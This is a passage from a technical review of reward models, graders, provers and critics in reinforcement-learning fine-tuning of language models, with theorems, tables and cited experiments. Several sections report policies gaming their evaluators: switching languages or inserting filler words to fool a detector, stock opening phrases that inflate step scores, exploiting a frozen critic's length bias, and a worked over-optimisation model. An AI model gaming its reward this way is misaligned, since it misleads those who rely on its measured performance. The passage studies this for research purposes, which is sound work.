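where the average runs over the training prompts and the variance is that of the initial policy. The Ω hides constants that depend on the size of the rise, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and the network. The bound holds for the true reward as well as the proxy. A small gradient at the start would not be enough to prove it, because the gradient could grow quickly once training began. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that low variance also makes the higher derivatives small.

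The bound grows slowly because of the cube root. In the three-answer example, a 1,600-fold difference in variance makes the minimum time about 12 times as long. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training with high variance will be fast.

The second theorem is that, for any initial policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes the true reward rise arbitrarily slowly, while some almost entirely inaccurate one makes it rise quickly. The slow model gives all the likely answers almost the same score but keeps them in the right order. The fast model gives one good answer a high score and may rank all the others backwards. If it does, and there are 1,000 possible answers, only the 999 pairs that include the good answer can be in the right order, out of 499,500, so its accuracy is at most 0.2%. Training still moves the policy towards the good answer, in a time at most proportional to one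 over that answer's initial probability.

According to the third theorem, different policies need different reward models. Suppose A and B are both good answers, and one reward model rewards only A while another rewards only B. A policy that sometimes writes A but almost never writes B learns quickly from the model that rewards A. The other model gives nearly everything this policy writes the same low score. The result is reversed for a policy that sometimes writes B but almost never writes A.

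The second and third theorems assume a policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, and all three assume exact gradients and very small steps. They also prove only that such reward models exist. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train policies well and others badly, so the theorems do not imply that accurate reward models tend to train policies badly.

### The experiments with Pythia-2.8B

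To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, to follow instructions. They used a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the true reward. They then trained five reward models on preference pairs that ArmoRM had labelled. The five differed in the share of prompts whose pairs came from the policy itself; the other pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers. They made a sixth reward model by shrinking the differences between ArmoRM's scores while keeping their order. They put all the models' rewards on a common scale, because multiplying every reward by *c* multiplies the variance by *c*².

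| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| True reward (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

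The perfectly accurate reward model with low variance raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, one of the proxies did better than training directly on the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. The proxies lost their early advantage with longer training, because the true reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and could fall as the policy exploited the proxy's errors.

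These correlations come from a handful of reward models. The researchers designed one of them to be accurate and unhelpful, and it lowers the correlations with accuracy. Among the five ordinary models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rise together, so comparing those five can't show which of the two matters. The evidence that variance has an effect of its own comes from the designed model.

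A second experiment trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but because it was inaccurate, it did not produce the largest rise in true reward.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not solve the problem, because when the variance is low, a gradient estimated from a few answers is mostly noise, and scaling amplifies the noise too. In preliminary tests, scaling did not change the trends. The Pythia runs used RLOO, an algorithm that subtracts the average score of the other answers but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which cancels any uniform compression of the scores in a group, so the designed model might have done less damage under GRPO. The division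 cannot help when all the scores are identical, which happens often with a grader that only passes or fails each answer.

### Groups in which every answer passes or fails

Suppose each answer passes with probability *p*, independently of the others, and GRPO draws *G* answers per prompt. The chance that all of them get the same verdict, so that the group gives no signal, is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

If each answer passes with probability *p*, the chance that all eight answers in a group get the same reward is about 1% at *p* = 0.5, 6% at *p* = 0.3 and 85% at *p* = 0.02. The chance also rises when the task is too easy, reaching 66% at *p* = 0.95. Groups of 64 would lower it to 27% at *p* = 0.02, but would require eight times as many answers.

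Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such groups silent. They also work out how much a mixed group teaches. If *k* of the *G* answers pass, the GRPO update for that prompt is exactly

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-),$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average gradients of log-probability for the passing and failing answers. The first factor is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight it is 0.5 when four answers pass, 0.33 when one passes and 0 when none do. GRPO has already divided by the standard deviation to get this result; without the division, the factor would be squared.

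Bay and Yearick estimated how common silent groups would be by applying the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts at each. At a group size of eight, 44% of groups would be silent. Drawing groups from the recorded attempts gave 43%, so assuming independence introduces little error. Another 2026 paper, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, trained a model only on problems it had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. With no reward signal, the KL penalty dominated the updates.

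### Strict graders and strong graders

A grader's pass rate depends on its errors as well as on how often the policy is right. If the grader accepts a share $t$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones, and the policy is right with probability $p$, the pass rate is $pt + (1-p)f$.

If a policy is right 30% of the time, a strong grader that makes no mistakes passes 30% of its answers and leaves 6% of groups with no learning signal. On the same task, a strict but less accurate grader might reject all of the policy's wrong answers but also 14 of every 15 right ones, perhaps because it requires a certain layout. It would then pass 2% of the answers and leave 85% of groups with no learning signal.

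If the policy is right only 2% of the time, a strong grader also gives every answer the same verdict in 85% of groups, and those groups provide no training signal. A more lenient grader would give more groups mixed verdicts, but not more information. If it also accepted 10% of wrong answers at random, the share of groups with identical verdicts would fall to 37%, but 83% of the answers it accepted would be wrong. A grader that accepts right answers at rate $t$ and wrong answers at rate $f$ gives an average reward of $f + (t-f)p$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate. Before GRPO's normalisation, its expected gradient is therefore $(t-f)$ times that of a perfect grader, so random errors can only weaken the expected signal, even when they make the scores vary more.

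Random grading errors may weaken the training signal very little in practice. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems with a grader that compared its answers with a reference. When Hou reversed 10% of the verdicts at random, two runs kept 91% and 106% of the gain from exact grading. With a grader that checked only the answer's format, runs kept 30% and 16%.

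Strictness does less harm when the policy can discover which answers the grader accepts. In an experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the grader rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first was nearly all the correct answers. The policies still improved after a delay. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo model learned to insert repetitive words that confused the language detector. But if a grader rejects every answer in a subject, the policy cannot learn anything from that subject.

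Real graders tend to reject correct answers most often on hard problems, where those rejections do the most harm. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that a verifier without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. If a policy solves a problem 10% of the time, rejecting 49% of its correct answers would raise the share of eight-answer groups in which no answer is rewarded from 43% to 66%.

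### Changing the prompts

If a group is silent because the task is too hard, one remedy is to change the task rather than the grader. With a bare instruction, Hou's model solved 0.08% of the problems, so 99.4% of groups would have been all wrong. With three worked examples in the prompt, it solved 18.3%, and about 80% of groups had mixed verdicts. Hou also trained the model on the bare question, where it initially solved 0.23%. After 80 steps, two such runs had reached 8.9% and 1.3%, while a run with the worked examples had reached about 53%. The model's early failures were mostly meaningless text rather than bad arithmetic, so the examples probably helped by showing it how to answer at all.

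Another approach is to filter prompts by pass rate. Bay and Yearick describe DAPO, a variant of GRPO that samples extra prompts and discards any whose answers all pass or all fail. They compared the methods in a simulation with 6,000 prompts, each represented by a single adjustable number. DAPO improved fastest on the hardest quarter of prompts, but it needed 3.5 times as many samples. The simulation leaves out any learning that a language model could transfer between problems.

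Filtering prompts after the policy has answered them wastes the discarded answers, so other methods try to choose useful prompts in advance. Before the policy has written any answers, *ThinkPrior* (2026) estimates each prompt's chance of producing a mixed group and ranks the prompts by that estimate. *MMR1* (2025) samples prompts according to their reward variance, justifying this with a theorem that the expected improvement from an update is at least proportional to that variance.

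Choosing prompts by pass rate effectively trains the policy on easier tasks first, because a hard problem enters training only once the policy sometimes solves it. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) connects this approach to older methods that pick tasks at the edge of an agent's competence, and extends it to open-ended tasks by adapting the prompts to the policy. However, filtering postpones the hardest problems without making them easier to solve.

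*Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) compares ways of learning from groups of answers that are all wrong. Two methods that change the loss without a teacher, for instance by penalising confident wrong answers more, scored close to the GRPO baseline. Two that trained on a teacher's solutions beat the baseline on image tasks but fell below it on text and video tasks, for students of both 0.8 and 2 billion parameters. The paper's own method, which brings the teacher in through the prompt, beat all four throughout.

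### Partial credit

A grader can also give partial credit, so that failed answers get different scores. Suppose an answer must meet two constraints, and the policy meets the first half the time and the second 2% of the time, independently. Only 1% of answers meet both, so with a pass/fail reward, all the answers get the same score in 92% of groups of eight. If each constraint is worth 0.5 points, this happens in fewer than 1% of groups. But nearly all the new differences in score come from the first constraint, which the policy can already meet.

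*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can trap a policy. In the simplest case it analyses, a softmax turns each answer's score into a probability, and the score grows at a rate of $\pi(y)\,(r(y)-V)$, where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's probability, $r(y)$ is its reward and $V$ is the policy's average reward. Suppose a mediocre answer has probability 0.1 and reward 0.8, the best answer has probability 0.001 and reward 1, and all other answers have reward −1. The average reward is then −0.818. The mediocre answer's score grows 89 times as fast as the best answer's, because the policy writes the mediocre answer 100 times as often.

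As the policy produces the mediocre answer more often, the best answer becomes even rarer, and the gradient fades because almost every output is the same. Shang and colleagues prove that the resulting delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. Giving the mediocre answer a low reward avoids this delay and speeds up training, even though the low reward is incorrect under the true reward.

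They also trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow pairs of writing constraints. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only that one, while an all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. Exceptions included cases where the policy learned both constraints quickly with partial credit and failed without it. The all-or-nothing reward also depends on the policy meeting both constraints at least occasionally. Another form of partial credit is feedback on single steps, where the reward for a step can be based on a *prover policy*'s chance of finishing from that step.

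### Rubrics and graded scores

For open-ended tasks, developers often have a judge check an answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and add up the results. This gives many possible scores instead of two, but the total can hide differences, because an answer that gains on one criterion and loses on another can end up with the same total as other answers. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), the weighted total had a variance of 0.10 within groups, while the separate scores for following instructions and for using context had a variance of 0.20.

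In an experiment from *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), more accurate judges produced worse policies. The researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy on science questions with different Qwen3 judges. Most of the judges were *probes*, small classifiers that read a frozen model's internal activations and return the probability that an answer meets a criterion. GPT-4o supplied the labels and scored the final policies. The accuracy figures are macro-F1, which averages performance over the criteria an answer meets and those it misses.

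| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o (macro-F1) | Policy's score after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained policy) | – | 0.232 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B model writing its verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The 8B probe was the most accurate at judging answers, but training with it gave the worst results. Xie and colleagues suggest this may be because the larger probes gave many answers scores near the limit of the scale, which left little variation within groups. That explanation fits the theory. They studied only one policy, and they fitted the probe for the main training run separately from those in the accuracy test.

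Larger judges can give less uniform scores. In *QUBRIC* (2026), a 235-billion-parameter judge produced slightly fewer groups of answers that all passed or all failed than the alternatives did, although a 32-billion-parameter judge also trained competitive policies. Developers can measure uniformity directly, as *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) does, by counting how often two answers in a group receive the same reward and how often all of them do.

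### Variation that teaches nothing

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that variance in reward helps when it separates better answers from worse ones, but does harm when it separates equally good answers, because the policy can learn to chase those differences. In one example, the task was to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, scored Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and Robert Farah at −19.3, though both won titles that year. It scored Jack Sock, who did not win a title that year, at −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

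One remedy is to merge scores that the reward model cannot reliably tell apart. This method runs the model several times with small random parts switched off, estimates how uncertain each score is, and gives answers with similar scores the same whole-number reward. This creates ties, which goes against the usual advice to raise reward variance.

Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with four reward models and two KL penalties, and compared results on three benchmarks. The merged scores did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and the researchers reported no significant losses. That tally makes the method look better than it was. With one reward model, the average on the MATH benchmark fell from 51.6 to 33.4 after one of the three runs failed, but the drop did not count as significant because the runs varied so much. The researchers also acknowledge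 that merging scores may slow learning.

Reward variance can stay high even when a policy isn't learning. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) found that variance on grade-school problems fell as small models improved. On harder problems, it stayed high for the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models, which the paper interprets as continued guessing. A drop in variance during training may therefore mean that the policy has mastered the task.

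Accuracy alone remains a poor predictor of how much a policy improves in training. Shang and colleagues trained four policies with 13 reward models each and found correlations below 0.4 between ranking accuracy and the gain in true reward, some negative. Ignoring mistakes that should not affect training usually improved the prediction, but the correlations stayed below 0.4. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its accuracy scores strongly predict results in *best-of-N* sampling, where a reward model picks one answer from several. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so their spread does not matter. For reinforcement learning, results also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family.

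At a larger scale, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on a 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy got the best results on a chat benchmark with the largest reward model, which had about ten times its parameters. Its accuracy on competition mathematics was also about 3% higher than with the smallest, which tended to reward longer answers. The comparison does not test the theory directly, because it varied the reward model's size rather than its reward variance.

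## Feedback on single steps from critics and prover policies

A reward that depends only on the final answer gives a wrong ten-step solution the same score whether the mistake came in the first step or the last. Feedback on single steps can give these solutions different scores, but the difficulty is deciding how to score each step.

### Value, Q-value and advantage

Reinforcement learning has standard measures for this. Let the state *s* be a problem together with the steps written so far, and let *a* be the next step. The *Q-value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that policy π reaches the right answer if it writes *a* and then finishes the solution itself. The *value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the average Q-value of the steps that π might write next. The *advantage* is the difference between the two:

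$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

If π succeeds 40% of the time from *s*, and 55% of the time once it has written *a*, the advantage of *a* is +0.15. Researchers usually estimate these success rates by having π finish the solution many times from the same point and counting the right answers.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, proposed rewarding a step by its advantage under a second policy, the *prover policy* μ. They train a network, which they call a *process advantage verifier*, to predict how much the step changes the prover's chance of success. Each step then receives the credit

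$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a),$$

where the first term carries the reward for the final answer and α sets the weight of the prover.

The prover has to differ from the policy. A policy-gradient update already weights each step by the policy's own advantage, so using the policy as its own prover only multiplies the update by 1 + α. Replacing the prover's advantage with its Q-value also fails. Policies that Setlur and colleagues trained this way learned to open every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". The Q-value of such a step is high because a capable prover is likely to succeed after it, but the advantage is about zero because the prover was just as likely to succeed before it.

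Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved a more general version of this. If the reward for each step is its advantage under any fixed prover policy, however strong or weak, the best achievable policy is the same as under the original reward. If the rewards are Q-values instead, the best policy can be different and worse. The advantages along a solution add up to the final reward minus the prover's chance of success at the start, so the choice of prover changes which steps get credit but not how solutions rank overall.

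That guarantee concerns the total over a whole solution. In the update that Setlur and colleagues use, each step gets the prover's advantage for that step but not for later ones. It therefore matters which steps get credit, and that depends on how strong the prover is.

### Provers that always or never succeed

Suppose a prover succeeds 99% of the time from every unfinished solution. Every step before the last then has an advantage of zero, and the last step has an advantage of +0.01 if the answer is right or −0.99 if it is wrong. If the prover succeeds only 1% of the time, the earlier steps still have an advantage of zero, and the last step has +0.99 or −0.01. In both cases only the last step gets feedback, and the ordinary reward already scores the final answer.

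To vary strength between these extremes, Setlur and colleagues use *best-of-K* provers, which write *K* completions and pick a right one if there is one. If a single completion succeeds with probability *q*, the prover's Q-value is

$$Q = 1-(1-q)^K.$$

If the policy succeeds 10% of the time after one step and 30% after another, the prover's Q-values for the two steps differ by 0.20 at *K* = 1, 0.42 at *K* = 4 and only 0.03 at *K* = 32, where the prover succeeds 97% of the time even after the worse step. The same calculation for an easier and a harder problem shows that the most useful *K* depends on how often the policy already succeeds.

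| *K* | Steps with *q* = 0.01 and 0.03 | Steps with *q* = 0.1 and 0.3 | Steps with *q* = 0.5 and 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| 32 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The difference peaks at about *K* = 54 on the hard problem, at *K* = 5 on the middle one and at *K* = 1 on the easy one. On the easy problem, every stronger prover of this kind separates the steps less well than the policy does. A weaker prover might do better there. If a policy succeeds 95% of the time after one step and 99% after another, a weaker model might succeed 40% and 70% of the time after the same steps, which is a much larger difference.

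### The policy-improvement bound

Setlur and colleagues call a prover *complementary* if it separates the policy's steps well without ranking them too differently from the policy's own chances of success. They express this as a lower bound on how much one small update improves the policy. With learning rate η and α = 1, the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[V^{\pi_{t+1}}(s)-V^{\pi_t}(s)\big] \;\gtrsim\; \eta\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi_t}[A^\mu(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_t}[A^\mu(s,a)\,A^{\pi_t}(s,a)]\Big].$$

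The first term measures how well the prover distinguishes between steps, and it has the same role that reward variance has for whole answers. The second term is negative when the prover favours steps that lower the policy's own chance of success. Together, they mean that the improvement is at least the prover's distinguishing power minus its misalignment with the policy.

The bound cannot be right as it stands. Suppose the policy is already certain to solve a problem after either of two steps, while the prover succeeds 90% of the time after one and 20% after the other. The first term is positive and the second is zero, so the bound promises an improvement that is impossible. The cause is a lost minus sign in the proof. For small updates, a direct calculation replaces the prover's variance with the policy's own:

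$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi_t}[A^{\pi_t}(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_t}[A^\mu(s,a)\,A^{\pi_t}(s,a)]\Big].$$

The prover now appears only in the second term. A wide spread in its advantages still helps, but only to the extent that those advantages agree with the policy's own chances of success. If the policy writes the 10% and 30% steps equally often, the immediate gain is 3.1 times that of the outcome reward alone with a best-of-4 prover and 1.2 times with best-of-32. With *K* = 1 it is 2 times, but only because the update doubles in size. In this example, a prover of intermediate strength still does best under the corrected formula.

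It gives less support to the claim that a prover can help a policy that almost never succeeds. Such a policy's own advantages are close to zero, so its first update gains almost nothing with any prover. The prover has to help gradually, over many updates, as its rewards move the policy towards partial solutions that the policy can sometimes finish.

A toy task in *Rewarding Progress* shows gains of this kind. The policy had to write a ten-token sequence containing a hidden run of tokens, and it received the outcome reward only for the complete run. The prover's strength setting controlled how heavily it favoured the next correct token. The policy started as an imitation of a model with strength 5. With a prover of strength 10, it reached 100% accuracy within 350 iterations, while training on the outcome reward alone was ineffective. Only provers with strengths from 8 to 15 helped. All were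 stronger than the initial policy, so the task is evidence that a prover can be too strong or too weak, but not that a prover weaker than the initial policy is useful.

### Experiments with Gemma models

In their October 2024 language-model experiments, Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on the MATH benchmark. They first used the step scores in beam search, which keeps the most promising partial solutions at each step and doesn't change the policy's parameters. With the 2B policy, a best-of-4 prover beat both best-of-2 and best-of-32 provers at every beam size.

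They also let each of the three models serve as prover for the others. The 2B policy did best with the 9B prover, and the 9B policy with the 27B prover. The 27B policy did better with the 9B prover than with itself as prover. This last result is limited evidence in favor of weak provers, because no prover stronger than the 27B model was tested, and a policy that serves as its own prover adds no information from another model.

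In reinforcement learning, a 2B prover worked better than a 9B prover for training both the 2B and 9B policies. Either prover fell behind the policy within a few updates, but its step rewards kept helping. Accuracy rose by 11% for the 2B policy and 15% for the 9B policy, more than 7% above training on the outcome reward alone. The 2B policy also reached the accuracy of outcome-only training about six times faster. Given 64 or more attempts per problem, the 2B policy trained only on the outcome reward solved fewer problems than the fine-tuned model it came from. The policy trained with step rewards stayed more than 7% ahead of the outcome-only policy at every number of attempts up to 128.

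These runs do not show that a weak overseer is enough by itself. The researchers estimated success rates from the 2B model's attempts, but the verifier that learned those rates and scored the steps was always a 9B network. The reward also included a check of the final answer against a reference. The researchers tried only two provers in reinforcement learning, so the results do not show which prover strength is best.

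### Later tests with step labels

Later experiments on a related task, labelling steps as correct or incorrect, are relevant to prover strength. *Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a *completer*, a model in the same role as a prover, to finish each partial solution eight times, and labelled a step correct if at least one completion reached the right answer. This is a best-of-8 test, so it saturates in the same way. If the completer can recover from a wrong step 30% of the time, the step has a 94% chance of being labelled correct.

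One of their examples asks for the sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133. The partial solution wrongly factors 133 as 13 × 10. A weak completer carries the mistake through to a fractional answer, but a strong one corrects the factoring and reaches the right answer, 205, which makes the wrong step look correct.

On 50 problems with human step labels, the labels from a weak completer, Mistral-7B, were 78.2% accurate and those from a strong one, Qwen2.5-72B, were 83.4%. On the steps where the two agreed, accuracy was 94.1%. It was only 82.3% when two weak completers agreed and 85.6% when two strong ones did, which suggests that weak and strong completers make different kinds of mistake. According to *SCAN* (2025), a weak completer that struggles even from correct steps places the first error too early, while a strong one that repairs mistakes places it too late.

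The clearest case of an overly capable completer is a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which would be classed as weak by its parameter count but reasons at length and often corrects itself. When Wang and colleagues used it as the completer, more than 98% of the steps were labeled correct, compared with 81% in their large set of labels from ordinary completers.

Choosing a better completer may not be enough. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) found that labels based on completions differed markedly from human labels, regardless of the completer's ability or the number of completions. But matching human labels is a different goal from measuring progress. Setlur and colleagues argue that a policy may need repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach an answer, so a recoverable mistake doesn't necessarily deserve a penalty. Near-uniform labels are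 a problem for both goals.

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) combines the two concerns in a formula for how much a reward model learns from a labelled step. The model learns most when the label is uncertain in advance and reliable. The signal is proportional to *q*(1 − *q*)(1 − 4η), where *q* is the probability that the step is correct and η is now the share of wrong labels. With no wrong labels, moving *q* from 0.5 to 0.98 cuts the signal from 0.25 to about 0.02. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the signal at *q* = 0.5 falls to 0.15.

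### What a critic's errors do

A critic also gives feedback on single steps, but it estimates the value of the policy in training, not that of a separate prover. PPO uses such a network. Without discounting of later rewards, the usual estimate of the advantage at step *t* is

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward received at that step, *V* is now the critic's estimate, and λ lies between 0 and 1.

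At λ = 0, the advantage of an intermediate step is the change in the critic's estimate. At λ = 1, the later estimates cancel, so the advantage is the final reward minus the critic's estimate before the step. Suppose a step raises the true chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6, but the critic estimates 0.4 before it and 0.3 after. With λ = 0, the advantage is −0.1, so the update discourages a good step. With λ = 1, it is +0.6 when the solution succeeds and −0.4 when it fails. The average is the correct +0.2, but the standard deviation is 0.49.

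More samples reduce variance but not the bias from an inaccurate critic, so how much an inaccurate critic harms training depends on the batch size. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared PPO with GRPO, which has no critic, in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally performed better with small batches. With larger batches, GRPO often outperformed versions of PPO that relied heavily on the critic's estimates and matched those that relied on them lightly. GRPO needed larger batches to catch up on longer and more complex tasks.

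### Shrinking the policy or the critic

In older reinforcement-learning work, the policy (there called the *actor*) and the critic usually had the same architecture. *Honey, I Shrunk The Actor* (Mysore, El Mabsout and colleagues, 2021) varied their sizes separately, starting with a one-dimensional tracking task that a single neuron can solve. A one-neuron policy failed to learn the task with a one-neuron critic, but learned it consistently with a critic that had two hidden layers of 16 neurons.

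They then tested up to four algorithms on each of eight control tasks and games. For each combination, they found the smallest policy and critic of equal size that came within 10% of a target score, then kept the critic at that size and shrank the policy further. Policies lost 77% of their parameters on average, though in three of the 23 combinations they could not shrink at all. On a simulated reaching task, changing the critic's size affected the critic's prediction error much more than changing the policy's size did. Mysore and colleagues conclude that the critic's capacity is often what limits learning. In the benchmark tasks, they never shrank only the critic, so the evidence there for a larger critic is partly indirect.

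Language models have made it practical to use a critic smaller than the policy, because the critic can start from a pretrained model instead of learning everything from rewards. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, trained an 8B policy with a 0.6B critic. The policy improved on its starting point but did worse than with a critic of its own size. A 1.7B critic could also guide the 8B policy. It failed with a 14B policy, but a 4B critic worked.

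The 0.6B critic gave useful guidance to a policy 13 times its size, while the 1.7B critic failed with one about 8 times its size, so these results do not point to a fixed size ratio. The 14B runs also used a harder set of training problems. A critic's success may therefore depend as much on the solutions it has to evaluate as on the size of the policy that writes them.

Two 1.7B critics could guide the 14B policy where one could not, provided they learned from different data. Critics that start from the same pretrained model and train on the same solutions make nearly identical estimates, so averaging them corrects little. Liu and colleagues therefore trained each critic on a separate half of the solutions to every problem. With two critics and an 8B policy, the policy's peak score rose steadily as the critics got larger, and Liu and colleagues recommend using the largest critics that fit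 in memory. All the models came from the Qwen3 family. The full method also changes which steps enter the update, so its lead over ordinary PPO doesn't reflect critic size alone.

More recent work also finds that critics need not match the policy in size. *HiPER* (2026) trained agents on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and varied the critic's size while keeping the policy's fixed. Moderately smaller critics, such as a 1.5B critic with a 7B policy, stayed competitive. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found that critics that generate text to reach an estimate gained more from extra parameters than critics that output a number directly.

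### Critic capacity and prover strength

A prover is strong if it can solve the problem, while a critic is strong if it can predict how often the current policy will solve it. A prover can be too strong, because one that succeeds from every step no longer distinguishes between steps. A perfect critic returns the policy's exact advantages, and nothing in the advantage formula makes further accuracy harmful, unlike with the discriminators whose gradient vanished as they approached perfection. *TPPO* (2026) is consistent with this, as its critic estimated values more accurately than PPO's at every position tested and its policy reached higher validation accuracy.

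A critic's parameter count is an unreliable measure of that accuracy. *T1* (2026), which trains agents that work in a computer terminal, uses a critic as large as the policy and tracks its *explained variance*, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a critic that always predicts the same number. In trial runs with a 27B model, raising the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's increased explained variance from −39, far worse than a constant prediction, to +0.11. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) estimated value from the policy's own internal activations and got better mathematics results than PPO with a separate critic of the policy's size. The policy evidently already contains much of the information a critic needs.

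A critic's mistakes are also less dangerous than a judge's as long as real rewards keep correcting it. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) removed that correction by freezing a critic from a PPO run on mathematics and using its estimates as the only reward. When the estimates were used as a continuous score, the policy at first outperformed one trained with real rewards, then lost the gain. The critic's score varied with solution length, so the policy could exploit it by writing longer or shorter solutions. Correcting for length and reducing the score to pass or fail prevented this.

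## How a policy comes to exploit a weak evaluator

A policy can exploit any overseer if no reference answer corrects the overseer's mistakes, as happened with the frozen critic. Such an overseer accepts some wrong answers from the start. Whenever the policy happens to write one, the update makes that answer and similar ones more likely. The next batch contains more of them, and the proxy reward rises.

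At first, the true reward often rises along with the proxy reward, because the policy also stops giving plainly bad answers. But once nearly all its answers score well, the policy can gain more proxy reward mainly by replacing right answers that the overseer underrates with wrong answers that the overseer overrates. Continuing to train after the true reward stops rising with the proxy reward is called *over-optimisation*.

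### A rare answer that scores too well

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, compare this process to natural selection. They use the replicator equation from evolutionary theory,

$$\dot p_i = p_i\,(f_i - \bar f),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the policy writes an answer of type *i*, $f_i$ is that type's average score and $\bar f$ is the average score of everything the policy writes. Types that score above average spread, and the rest shrink. If the scores stay fixed, the probability of each type after training for a time *t* is proportional to $p_i(0)\,e^{f_i t}$.

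Suppose a policy starts with 30% right answers, 69.9% ordinary wrong answers and 0.1% wrong answers of a kind the overseer always accepts. The overseer accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the ordinary wrong ones.

| Training time *t* | KL from the start | Right answers | Overrated wrong answers | Proxy reward | Share of wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 30.0% | 0.1% | 0.41 | 20% |
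| 5 | 0.90 | 92.9% | 0.5% | 0.85 | 26% |
| 10 | 1.19 | 98.9% | 0.9% | 0.90 | 85% |
| 40 | 1.65 | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.92 | 100% |
| 60 | 3.79 | 42.6% | 57.4% | 0.96 | 100% |
| 80 | 6.08 | 9.1% | 90.9% | 0.99 | 100% |

The proxy reward rises throughout, while accuracy peaks just after *t* = 10 and then collapses. The overseer never changes, but its false-positive rate climbs from 20% to 100% because nearly all of the policy's remaining wrong answers are the kind the overseer accepts. Accuracy stops improving when that rate passes 90%, the rate at which the overseer accepts right answers.

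The collapse happens only if the overrated answers score higher than the right ones. If the overseer accepted every right answer, overrated answers would level off at about 0.3%. Such rare answers may also become common much more slowly in real training. Rad and colleagues' equation for GRPO, which includes only right and wrong answers, has an extra factor of $p(1-p)$, or about 0.001 for an answer with a probability of 0.1%.

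### Errors that a policy can reproduce

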